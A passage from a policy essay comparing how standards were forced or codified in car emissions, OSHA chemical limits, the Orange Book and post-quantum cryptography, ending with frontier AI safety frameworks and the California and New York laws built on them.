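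The oil industry had to change too, because lead in gasoline ruins catalytic converters. In December 1972, EPA issued a rule to make gasoline with at most 0.05 grams of lead per gallon generally available by July 1974. Texaco had doubted that it could deliver fuel with less than 0.07 grams per gallon to service stations. The carmakers could not have met the limits alone, so a law that bound only them would probably have failed.

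Nitrogen oxides took longest to control because the chemistry is harder. The first converters added oxygen to hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, but nitrogen oxides have to lose oxygen. A three-way converter can do both at once, but only if the engine burns very close to 14.7 pounds of air for each pound of gasoline. Holding that ratio while someone drives requires an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a computer that adjusts the fuel. Three-way converters became common in the 1981 model year, when the nitrogen oxide limit fell to 1.0 gram. A 1990 law imposed the original limit of 0.4 gram.

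These dates refer to cars passing the official test, which was usually run on well-maintained prototypes. Ordinary owners may neglect maintenance or disable the controls. EPA and California later required carmakers to test customers' cars at low, medium and high mileage, whether or not the cars had been properly maintained. Both regulators can order recalls when a model fails.

### Why the forcing partly worked

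In 1969, the Department of Transportation proposed to make the same carmakers install airbags, which, like catalytic converters, did not yet exist in production cars. Carmakers adopted converters within a few years, but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly two decades. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, attribute the difference to politics and to how regulators carried out the two policies, rather than to the cost or complexity of the devices.

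The comparison weakens a popular explanation that forcing works when a few large firms dominate an industry, because the same few firms faced both mandates. Having few firms makes a rule easier to supervise, but that evidently isn't enough for forcing to work.

A usable test seems to matter more. EPA had a laboratory procedure for measuring emissions from the beginning, whereas a federal appeals court sent the airbag rule back in 1972 because the specified crash-test dummy could not give consistent results. Frontier AI developers are as few as the carmakers were, but most of the harms that worry regulators have no measure comparable to grams of pollutant per mile.

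Penalties also need to be credible, and it was doubtful that EPA would use the harshest ones in the emissions law. EPA could refuse to certify a model, which kept it off the market, and the law allowed fines of up to $10,000 per car. But the D.C. Circuit pointed out that about one American job in seven depended on car production and that EPA would never shut the industry down. There were so few carmakers that each was too important to ban. *Technology Forcing* (1990), a legal commentary, describes the general problem that firms can count on someone stepping in to relieve them when a rule demands too much.

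Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008) report that General Motors and Ford invested heavily in research and equipment. They cite *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) as suggesting that Chrysler may have held back because it did not expect EPA to enforce the law. The repeated extensions show that Chrysler had some reason to doubt enforcement.

The interim limits probably saved the policy. Nobody believed that EPA would shut down the industry over a limit of 0.41 grams, but it could enforce a limit of 1.5 grams, which Ford had nearly offered to meet. The industry would have had less reason to accept even that limit without the statutory target behind it. California also pressed the industry, and an article published by Resilience argues that the technology would have developed more slowly without the state's tough standards in the early 1970s.

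The law also produced information. The 1969 antitrust suit had ended in a settlement that barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls, so nobody knew the full extent of what was possible. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* examines how EPA's assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975 helped to establish this. A company that wanted an extension had to show what it had tried, and its rivals and suppliers testified too. By early 1973, EPA's own tests showed that two smaller Japanese companies, Honda and the maker of Mazda, had cars that met the 1975 limits for 50,000 miles. The American companies could still raise objections about cost and larger engines, but could no longer claim that nobody knew how to meet the limits.

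Finally, the required technology has to be reasonably close. Prototype converters for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide existed in 1970, and cars met those limits five or six years late. The sensors and computers needed to control nitrogen oxides were further off, and cars met that limit about two decades late. In 1990, California ordered carmakers to start selling cars with no exhaust emissions. The target was very easy to measure and the regulator had a strong record, but carmakers could not build such cars at a reasonable price, and the state had to scale the rule back.

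### A 1968 list becomes law

OSHA, by contrast, began with existing standards. Section 6(a) of its founding law gave it two years to adopt "national consensus" standards and existing federal standards without a hearing or public comment. In 1971, it issued about 425 permissible exposure limits, which cap the amount of a substance in the air that workers breathe.

Most of these came from a list that the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) published in 1968. ACGIH is a private organization whose members work in government agencies and universities, so the list did not simply reflect industry's preferences. The government had already applied it to federal contractors, and OSHA extended it to employers in general. The Eleventh Circuit traces this history in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (1992) and quotes ACGIH's warning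 that some of its limits protected against illness, while others only kept workers reasonably free from irritation or nuisance.

Compliance was testable from the first day. Most limits are averages over an eight-hour shift, so an inspector can sample the air near a worker's face and compare the result with the table. There is even a formula for mixtures, which OSHRC's *Senco Products, Inc*, a decision of the tribunal that hears employers' appeals against OSHA, sets out:

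E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

Each C is the measured concentration of a substance, each L is that substance's limit, and E must not exceed 1. A workshop with two solvents, each at 60% of its limit, has an E of 1.2 and breaks the rule, even though each solvent is within its own limit.

The quick procedure expired after two years. From then on, OSHA had to change each limit under section 6(b), which requires public notice, comment and a hearing if anyone asks for one. In 1980, the Supreme Court ruled that OSHA must also first show that current exposure poses a "significant risk". By 1988, the agency had completed 24 rules for specific substances. At that pace, working through the original 425 would take about 300 years. A union leader told a Senate committee that the process was "frustrating and painfully slow" (Multinational Monitor, 1992).

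ACGIH, meanwhile, kept revising its own list every year.

### The attempt to update everything at once

In June 1988, OSHA proposed to update its outdated exposure limits in a single rule. The final version, issued in January 1989, covered 428 substances. It lowered 212 limits, created 164 new ones and left 52 unchanged. About 90% of the final limits matched ACGIH's recommendations. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year, which is also a rough estimate of the annual harm from the outdated limits.

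Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, both sued. The industry groups objected that OSHA had lumped too many substances together to justify any of the limits properly. The union thought many of the new limits were still too weak. At the new limit for vinyl bromide, for example, OSHA's own figures implied 40 extra deaths per 1,000 exposed workers.

In 1992, the Eleventh Circuit struck down the whole rule. The court accepted that OSHA could cover many substances at once and use ACGIH's work, but it required evidence for each limit. OSHA had usually just summarized a few studies and then stated a limit, without estimating how much risk the substance posed at existing exposure levels. It had also looked at broad sectors of the economy, rather than particular industries, to judge whether firms could comply.

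The revision failed even though it mostly codified newer practice. OSHA had based it on what firms were already achieving or could achieve with off-the-shelf equipment, and said it hardly forced firms to develop new technology. The judges cited this against the agency, asking why employers needed four years to install equipment that already existed.

The judges said OSHA might be right that no faster method was practical, but that only Congress could authorize the shortcut. Congress did not do so, and OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1993) formally revoked the new limits. The old limits applied again, and the 164 newly covered substances were left with none.

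In *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), OSHA asked the public for ideas about updating its chemical exposure limits. Roughly 400 of the limits, or 95%, had not changed since 1971, according to ISHN's *OSHA* (2015). The agency's head called them "dangerously out of date". OSHA has since issued new rules for silica and beryllium, but OSHA (2019) still described the current limits as based on the 1968 list.

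### Perchloroethylene

For example, OSHA's legal limit for perchloroethylene, a solvent used in dry cleaning and to remove grease in factories, is 100 parts per million (ppm), averaged over eight hours. ACGIH now recommends 25 ppm.

The 1989 rule would have lowered the legal limit to 25 ppm. OSHA's risk model predicted 6.4 extra deaths per 1,000 workers even at 10 ppm, and OSHA treats one in 1,000 as significant. If the risk rises in proportion to exposure, which is only a rough assumption, there would be about 64 extra deaths per 1,000 workers at 100 ppm.

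Dry cleaners told the court that even 25 ppm was not feasible, although by their own account workplaces with newer equipment already averaged 23.2 ppm. The judges noticed this, but they also found that OSHA had compared the dry cleaners' costs with the revenues of a sector that included funeral homes, barbers and shoe repairers. OSHA had not analyzed costs for factories that used the solvent to remove grease. The judges could not tell from the record whether the union was right that 10 ppm was achievable or the industry was right to object.

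With the rule gone, the legal limit returned to more than four times the level that well-equipped dry cleaners were already achieving. A standard that starts by describing existing practice can end up much weaker than that practice. In December 2024, EPA used a separate chemicals law to set a limit of 0.14 ppm for some of the solvent's industrial uses, about 700 times stricter than OSHA's.

### Was codifying the mistake?

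Congress's decision to adopt an old list was only part of the problem, because better limits were not a realistic alternative in 1971. If OSHA had needed a full hearing for each substance, most of the 425 would probably have had no federal limit for decades. The 164 substances that gained limits in 1989 and then lost them give some idea of the likely result. It is hard to know how much illness the 1971 limits prevented, but employers had to comply with them almost at once.

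The revision procedure did more harm than the initial choice of limits. ACGIH had better limits, OSHA wanted to adopt them, and many workplaces could already meet them, but the law lacked a practical way to update limits as new evidence emerged. Congress had let OSHA adopt hundreds of limits with almost no justification but required a detailed case to change any one of them.

Procedure was only part of the problem. OSHA could have updated its limits in smaller batches with fuller explanations, and it waited 17 years before trying a general update. Industry opposition would also have slowed any procedure that gave companies a hearing. Making the law follow ACGIH's list automatically would not have been easy either, because it would have let a private organization change employers' legal duties every year, and some of the list's limits addressed nuisance rather than illness.

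The car limits were much easier to revise than OSHA's, but the revisions mostly delayed them. EPA could suspend the limits for a year, and Congress could not ignore an industry that employed so many voters. Because the car limits started far beyond current practice, they could be delayed repeatedly and still require a large improvement. OSHA's limits started at or near current practice, so any improvement depended on the revision procedure, which hardly worked.

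## Computer security: the Orange Book and post-quantum cryptography

In August 1983, the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a grading scheme for secure computers whose top grade no commercial product could yet meet. Unlike carmakers, which had to meet emission limits to sell cars at all, computer companies could ignore the grades unless they wanted government customers. The department hoped that the prospect of government sales would be enough to persuade companies to meet the grades. By 1998, its evaluators had completed only four evaluations at the top grade. In 2016, NIST began work on cryptography to defend against attacks by large quantum computers, although none existed. It published three finished standards in 2024.

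### Grades from D to A1

Early military computers processed one batch of work at a time inside locked vaults. By the late 1960s, many people could use one machine at once, and the Air Force's airlift command wanted to keep information about classified missions on a computer that people without security clearance also used. In 1970, a Defense Department task force advised that the technology of the time could not do this safely.

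Lipner (2015) took part in what followed and describes it in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. He worked on the Air Force's early projects, reviewed the grading scheme before publication and later managed a computer maker's attempt at the top grade.

The Air Force's researchers began with two rules, known as the Bell–LaPadula model. A user may not read anything above their clearance, and a program that can read secret data may not write to a less secret file. The second rule guards against a Trojan horse, a program that does its advertised job while quietly copying secrets to where an outsider can read them. To enforce the rules, the researchers proposed a security kernel, software that checks every access and is small enough to analyze completely.

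The Pentagon first planned to have contractors build such systems, then decided to grade commercial products instead. It set up an evaluation center at the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981. The criteria appeared in 1983, and the revised version, the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), is known as the Orange Book. Its classes were ranked, much like the assurance levels that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes for AI companies, and each class included the requirements of those below it.

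| Class | What it added | Example that officials gave in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Little or no protection | Any unevaluated product |
| C1 | Users decide who may open their files | Unix |
| C2 | Finer control over access, and audit records | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Secrecy labels, with rules that users cannot override | A Honeywell system modified for the military |
| B2 | A documented formal model of the security policy | Multics, as modified for the Pentagon |
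| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | A version of Multics that nobody had finished |
| A1 | A formal proof that the design fits the model | SCOMP and other systems under development |

The Orange Book's lower classes codified what some products already did, while its upper classes anticipated products that officials hoped to see. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a retrospective by Schaefer, another contributor, describes the book's contents as what many researchers considered "the soundest proven principles and practices". But these were mostly the practices of a small research community, and computer companies had little experience with them.

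### What A1 required

To earn an A1 rating, a company had to write a mathematical specification of its system and use a verification tool endorsed by the center to show that the specification obeyed the security model. It did not have to prove that the program matched the specification. Early drafts included a higher class, A2, that would have required this proof, but the final version moved the idea to a speculative section on what might lie "beyond A1".

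The reason was the amount of skilled labor that verifying code required. On one of the few projects that had verified actual code, a trained specialist managed perhaps two to six lines per working day, and the whole field probably had fewer than 200 such people. The kernel of SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, had about 10,000 lines. At that rate, assuming 250 working days a year, verifying it would have taken between 7 and 20 person-years. A later kernel from Digital Equipment had almost 50,000 statements and would have taken 33 to 100 person-years.

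Two specialists in automated proof, Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, called the compromise a "travesty of mathematical proof". They objected that one team could write the code while another wrote specifications that had little to do with it. This happened on Autodin II, a military network that the Pentagon cancelled in 1982. The programmers finished first, and the mathematicians ended up deriving their specification from the code.

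Peter Neumann, who had spent years trying to design a provably secure operating system, defended the compromise. He argued that proving the code matches the specification achieves nothing if the specification is wrong, so the work should start with the design. He also thought a complete proof would be out of date by the time anyone finished it, because the system would have changed.

Even a perfect proof would have ruled out only the leaks that the model described. Suppose a top-secret program and an uncleared program can both open the same unclassified file, and the computer blocks changes to a file while someone is reading it. The top-secret program can open the file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. The uncleared program tries to write to the file, notes whether the computer refuses, and receives the secret one digit at a time. Neither program has broken either rule. Engineers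 called these leaks covert channels and found they could slow the leaks but not remove them all.

### Disputes over the text

Government teams evaluated each product against the criteria, and the results surprised companies that had helped shape those criteria. Officials had named IBM's security add-on, RACF, as a candidate for C2, but it received only a C1 in 1984, apparently because a new file might still contain data from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought preventing this would slow the system too much, but a competing product did prevent it and received a C2.

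That requirement was at least clear from the text, but others were not. C2 called for control over access to "named objects", and evaluators and companies argued over whether this included the channels that programs use to exchange messages. According to Lipner, the writers had worked together for years and shared an understanding of such terms, but the evaluators who later applied them were different people. An online forum for these questions collected more than 2,500 entries. In one from 1988, "security relevant" meant "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

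The drafts gave examples of real systems for each class, like those in the table, but the center removed them before publication. For several classes, these examples could have served much like the reference implementations that Cargill recommends.

Evaluators also began to ask for detailed design documents at C2 and B1, where the Orange Book required little. They said they could not understand the products otherwise, which may well have been true. Companies hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but that their own programmers did not use.

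### Few systems and fewer customers

Lipner lists 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, some of them repeat evaluations of newer versions. Only 15 were at B2 or above, including four at A1. SCOMP received the first A1 rating in 1985. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military data network, received an A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

The market changed while Digital Equipment was developing its A1 system. The company judged in 1982 that such a system was feasible and had a prototype running by 1984, but outside customers did not fully test it until late 1989. By then Digital was selling faster machines than the one the system ran on, and customers had moved from shared computers to workstations. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting machines in an office. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the product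 in 1990. Export controls would also have made it hard to sell, even to some NATO allies.

The security features delayed products and made them expensive, so government buyers often waived their own requirements and bought something newer. With fewer sales, vendors had to charge more for each secure system. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP. When it considered a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3.

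Faster evaluation would have helped, but probably not enough. Digital gave up on its system before it was rated because it did not expect enough sales. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorized changes to data than about keeping it secret, and had no use for military classifications. Even the military struggled with the rules. In an experiment with secure military messages, a system built on the Bell–LaPadula model was almost unusable.

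The center lowered its ambitions. A 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. Companies did get their ordinary operating systems evaluated at that level, but a rating applied only to a particular configuration. As late as 1996, Windows NT had its C2 rating only on a computer with no network connection and its floppy drive disabled.

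By then, European countries had created their own criteria, because the center evaluated only American companies' products. Companies that wanted to sell in both the United States and Europe had to pay for two evaluations. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced both sets of criteria at the end of the 1990s. It kept the heavy documentation until independent researchers showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014, the American branch said that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost and limited itself to testing specific features.

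Lipner concludes that the Orange Book probably did more harm than good. The strongest argument in its favor is that most operating systems now have the features its C2 class required, though he doubts that companies needed the government's encouragement to add them. The cancellation of his own product may color his judgment, but the sales figures support him. The Orange Book assumed that customers would want what its higher security classes required, and hardly anyone did.

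### Cheaper proofs

The cost of verification has since fallen sharply. In 2009, Australian researchers completed a proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matches its specification, which is roughly what A2 would have required. Verifying the kernel's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is fewer than two lines of code per person per working day, no faster than the specialists of the 1980s, although the seL4 team probably proved more about each line.

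Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argued that language models would change this because their mistakes do not matter. A small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again. Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification start-up.

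The project started from fuzzing tests, small programs that feed a library many strange inputs to see whether it crashes, but that can try only some of the possible inputs. Claude had to prove that the test program would not crash from a memory error on any input up to 64 megabytes. The proofs cover the compiled instructions that the processor runs, so they hold even if the compiler is faulty. When a bug in the library made such a crash possible, Claude had to fix it before completing the proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации*… (2026) reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

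People no longer had to write the proofs, but the proofs were long. OpenNET reports a total of about 180 million lines, and about 600,000 for a program with 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines of proof per instruction. By comparison, seL4 had needed 23 lines of proof for each line of source code, which usually becomes several instructions.

Most of the results are narrower than "formally verified" suggests. A library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer, and the proofs cover single-threaded test programs, not everything someone might build with the library. In one case Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, follows the published specification for its format.

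Other groups have published comparable work. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering an entire program on x86, a processor family that is much more common than the one Anthropic used and harder to model. At Google, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on 26,000 lines that describe the processor and define "secure". The checker can confirm that the proofs follow from those lines, but people still have to decide whether the lines are right.

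In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that writing the specification has therefore become the bottleneck. Errors can also occur in software that the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an attack on a verified version of zlib that exposed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used to verify it.

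None of these proofs concerns the behavior of an AI model. The software that runs a language model is ordinary code, so someone could prove that it never crashes or that it keeps one customer's data away from another's. To prove that the model itself never helps anyone build a weapon, an engineer would first need a mathematical definition of "help", and nobody has a satisfactory one. Cheaper verification could still affect AI standards indirectly, for example by making it reasonable to require verified software around the computers that store a model.

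The Orange Book's treatment of A2 looks sensible in hindsight. It described code verification as desirable and likely to be required eventually, but did not make it a class. If it had required code verification in 1983, the industry might have waited decades for a way to comply at reasonable cost.

### Preparing for a quantum computer

Much of Internet security relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, such as factoring a very large number. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve several of these problems quickly. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with problems that should also be hard for quantum computers.

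NIST had good reason to start before anyone built the machine, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years needed to switch to new cryptography, and z the years until a suitable quantum computer exists. There is a problem if

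x + y > z

For example, suppose medical records must stay secret for 20 years, the switch takes 10, and the machine arrives in 25. A record sent just before the switch is complete must stay secret until year 30, but an eavesdropper who kept a copy could read it from year 25.

In December 2016, NIST asked cryptographers worldwide to propose replacements. It received 82 proposals by the deadline a year later and accepted 69 as complete. Each team had to publish the things that OSI's first users had lacked: a full specification, a working implementation, sample results for checking other implementations, and an analysis of known attacks.

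NIST also set targets for strength. At the lowest level, breaking a scheme had to take at least as much work as trying every key of AES-128, a standard cipher with 2¹²⁸ keys. Nobody can test this directly because it would take too long, just as nobody can run a machine for a billion hours to look for one failure. But cryptographers can search for a faster attack and publish any they find, so that others can check the mathematics or run the attack themselves.

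### Rainbow and SIKE

Cryptographers found many attacks on the candidate algorithms. NIST reduced the field to 26 candidates in 2019 and 15 in 2020, dropping some because of these attacks and others because they were slow or had very large keys.

Rainbow, a digital signature method published in 2005, was one of the seven finalists among those 15. In February 2022, Ward Beullens of IBM showed how to recover a secret key for its smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop. Larger keys would have restored some of the lost strength but made Rainbow less practical, and NIST did not select it.

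SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, lasted slightly longer. On 5 July 2022, NIST chose four schemes to standardize and kept four others, including SIKE, for further study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack that broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack relied on a theorem from 1997. The idea behind SIKE had been public since 2011, and specialists had spent years looking for weaknesses.

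Both attacks, on two of the competition's better-known candidates, ran on ordinary computers, though NIST had designed the competition around the threat from future quantum computers. If a committee had chosen Rainbow or SIKE in 2017 and governments had required it, as they had required OSI, the damage could have been severe.

In August 2024, NIST published its first three post-quantum standards. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for much longer. It is slower than ML-DSA and its signatures are larger, but it should remain secure if someone finds a general weakness in lattices. In 2025, NIST also chose HQC, which uses a third kind of mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM.

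### HAWK

NIST had meanwhile invited more signature schemes, partly to depend less on lattices. One candidate, HAWK, still used lattices but relied on a different problem from the published standards. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic announced an attack in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* on 28 July 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a way to halve HAWK's effective key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

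Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits, and each bit doubles the work needed to break it, so halving the strength cuts the work by far more than half. An attack that reduced a scheme from 128 bits to 64 would make it about 18 billion billion times easier to break. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so it didn't need to be replaced.

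After this episode, two years of human review seems less reassuring. The episode also means NIST can have every remaining candidate attacked far more thoroughly, and fairly cheaply, before it decides.

This only works if attackers publish what they find. In early December 2026, according to Digg's summary, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research. The companies had told the government about weaknesses that they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December), they said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because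 no one can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Temporary secrecy is reasonable when a weakness affects systems in use. But if secrecy becomes routine, outsiders won't know whether a candidate has survived every attack or only the published ones.

### Why anticipation was workable

NIST could write standards against a future attacker because candidate algorithms already existed. Cryptographers had studied lattice-based schemes since the 1990s and code-based ones since 1978. They also knew a good deal about the attacker's abilities, because Shor and others had worked out on paper what a large quantum computer could do, though nobody had built one. The abilities of future AI models are much harder to predict, and standards committees have no comparable theory for doing so.

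NIST's project also did not depend on any one candidate. It started with dozens and kept considering several kinds of mathematics, so losing Rainbow and SIKE removed some variety but did not stop the project. The Orange Book had based its upper classes on one view of security, and when customers did not want it, the evaluators had little else to offer above C2. The new cryptography is also much less disruptive for customers. A browser or messaging app can adopt it in an update that most people never notice, whereas a B1 system changed how people could share files.

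Outsiders can attack an AI developer's safeguards in a similar way, and a successful attack is just as hard to dispute. But companies usually have one set of safeguards per model rather than dozens of candidates, and much of the testing happens when the model is already in use or about to be.

Surviving attack still does not prove that a scheme is secure. Rainbow had been public for 17 years when Beullens broke it, and the idea behind SIKE had been public for 11 years when SIKE was broken. No one has proved that the lattice problems behind ML-KEM are hard, even for ordinary computers. The proofs for Signal cannot settle this, because security proofs for protocols normally start from the assumption that the underlying problems are hard. Engineers therefore often combine a new scheme with an old one, so that an attacker has to break both. Google and Cloudflare did this when they tried SIKE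 on real web connections in 2019, three years before researchers broke it. Signal does the same in its post-quantum key exchange.

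## Company safety frameworks as the basis for US law and a formal standard

Frontier AI companies wrote their own safety policies before lawmakers and standards bodies began to build on them. Officials and researchers, by contrast, wrote the Orange Book for computer companies, most of which ignored its higher security classes. A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. In June 2026, a US standards body invited people to help write a formal standard that draws on AI companies' safety policies.

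### What the frameworks contain

The policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, consist mainly of promises that take effect when a model reaches a capability threshold. For example, a company might promise that if a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the company will filter the model's answers before developing or deploying it further. It might also promise tighter security for the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

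*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists nine elements that recur in the frameworks. Besides thresholds and protections, they include conditions for halting a release or a training run, rules on when and how thoroughly to test, and a procedure for updating the policy. Companies apply these elements differently. NVIDIA and Cohere emphasize risks in particular domains rather than catastrophes, while xAI and Magic rely more than most on benchmark scores.

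The first frameworks appeared in late 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and METR published a primer on such frameworks. Governments then helped the frameworks spread. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks of their own. Twelve had done so when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed them. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

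Calling these frameworks "current practice" is slightly generous. The Frontier Model Forum points out that they have to prepare for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged, so many of the promises concern situations that no company had faced when it made them. Companies also tend to promise to develop a protection without specifying what it will be. A committee that copied these passages into a standard would be codifying intentions, with little more evidence that the measures work than there usually is for an anticipatory standard.

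### Two California bills

California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September after strong industry opposition. A year later he signed SB 53, by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute, compares both bills with seven other sets of rules in its *Toward a Federal Framework*.

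| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| **Others with duties** | Operators of large computing clusters, and auditors | None |
| **Safety policy** | Write one, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Write one, follow it and publish it |
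| **Release** | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| **Shutdown** | The developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement |
| **Outside audit** | Every year | Optional, but the developer must describe its use of outside assessors |
| **Serious incidents** | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

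Both bills required a written safety policy, which several companies already had by 2024. SB 1047 would also have imposed many requirements beyond what companies already had in place, such as making cluster operators check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

Newsom gave a different reason for the veto, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. But SB 53 has the same focus, and its revenue test makes it even narrower. An earlier draft would have let the state's attorney general propose adding smaller developers, subject to the legislature's approval, but legislators dropped that provision too.

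CSIS concludes that the strictest approaches to regulating frontier models failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. New York's RAISE Act followed the same course as the California bills. Early versions would have required outside evaluation and barred developers from releasing high-risk models, but neither provision survived. California's legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it. Once SB 53 became a benchmark, the New York law and a Massachusetts bill quickly moved toward it, which CSIS suggests may be a "lock-in effect".

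This is a reasonable reading of a handful of bills, but the bills were hardly independent of one another. The same few companies lobbied on all of them, and many of the same experts and advocacy groups advised on them.

Most of the stricter SB 1047 requirements that legislators rejected were already feasible, though costly or unwelcome. A developer in 2024 could have hired an auditor or built a way to shut down the copies of a model under its control, and an inspector could have checked both. The main exception was the ban on releases that posed an "unreasonable risk", because no known test could have settled whether a model complied. SB 1047 contained little that resembled the limit carmakers faced in 1970, which no car on sale could meet, so its defeat is better evidence about the industry's political strength than about the dangers of anticipatory standards.

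Illinois is an exception because its SB 315 makes outside evaluation compulsory. Evaluators must report any noncompliance they find and can face penalties themselves. Virginia and Connecticut have adopted a model based on independent verification organizations. Legislators can evidently go beyond common practice sometimes, at least when they require something companies could already buy.

### What is in force

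SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Counting Illinois, three states had laws on frontier safety frameworks by August 2026, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

Congress was still weighing its own measures. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a discussion draft that used the same core elements as the state laws and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passes something similar, a format that two companies and a nonprofit devised in 2023 will have become national law within a few years. ARI also complained that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Developers can't prepare for criteria they haven't seen, and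 outsiders can't tell whether officials apply them consistently.

SB 53 mostly requires developers to keep promises they choose themselves. The law lists the topics a framework must address, including thresholds, mitigations and the security of model weights, but the developer decides what to say about each. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is harder to establish whether the company has followed it. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

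The law may encourage vaguer frameworks, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to pause development at a precisely defined threshold. One small sign of this is that Anthropic published a separate compliance document in December 2025, and Stelling and colleagues scored the company's voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive.

Safety frameworks are easier to revise than OSHA's chemical limits, because SB 53 lets a large developer change its framework at any time if it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. These changes can weaken a framework as well as strengthen it. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, but the company left them out of the final version in August 2025, a month after it released Grok 4, which exceeded them on cybersecurity tests. SB 53 would now require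 a large developer to explain such a change but would not prevent it.

The law could also give weight to a formal standard created after the law was written. A developer's framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Once a national standard for frontier AI risks exists, every large developer will have to explain how it incorporates that standard.

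### From shared guidance to INCITS 594

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by the leading developers, has worked since 2023 to turn separate company policies into common guidance. The publications listed in its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* start with an explainer on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Later briefs cover the components of a framework and the choice of thresholds. The Forum's technical reports cover thresholds, capability tests, mitigations and third-party assessments.

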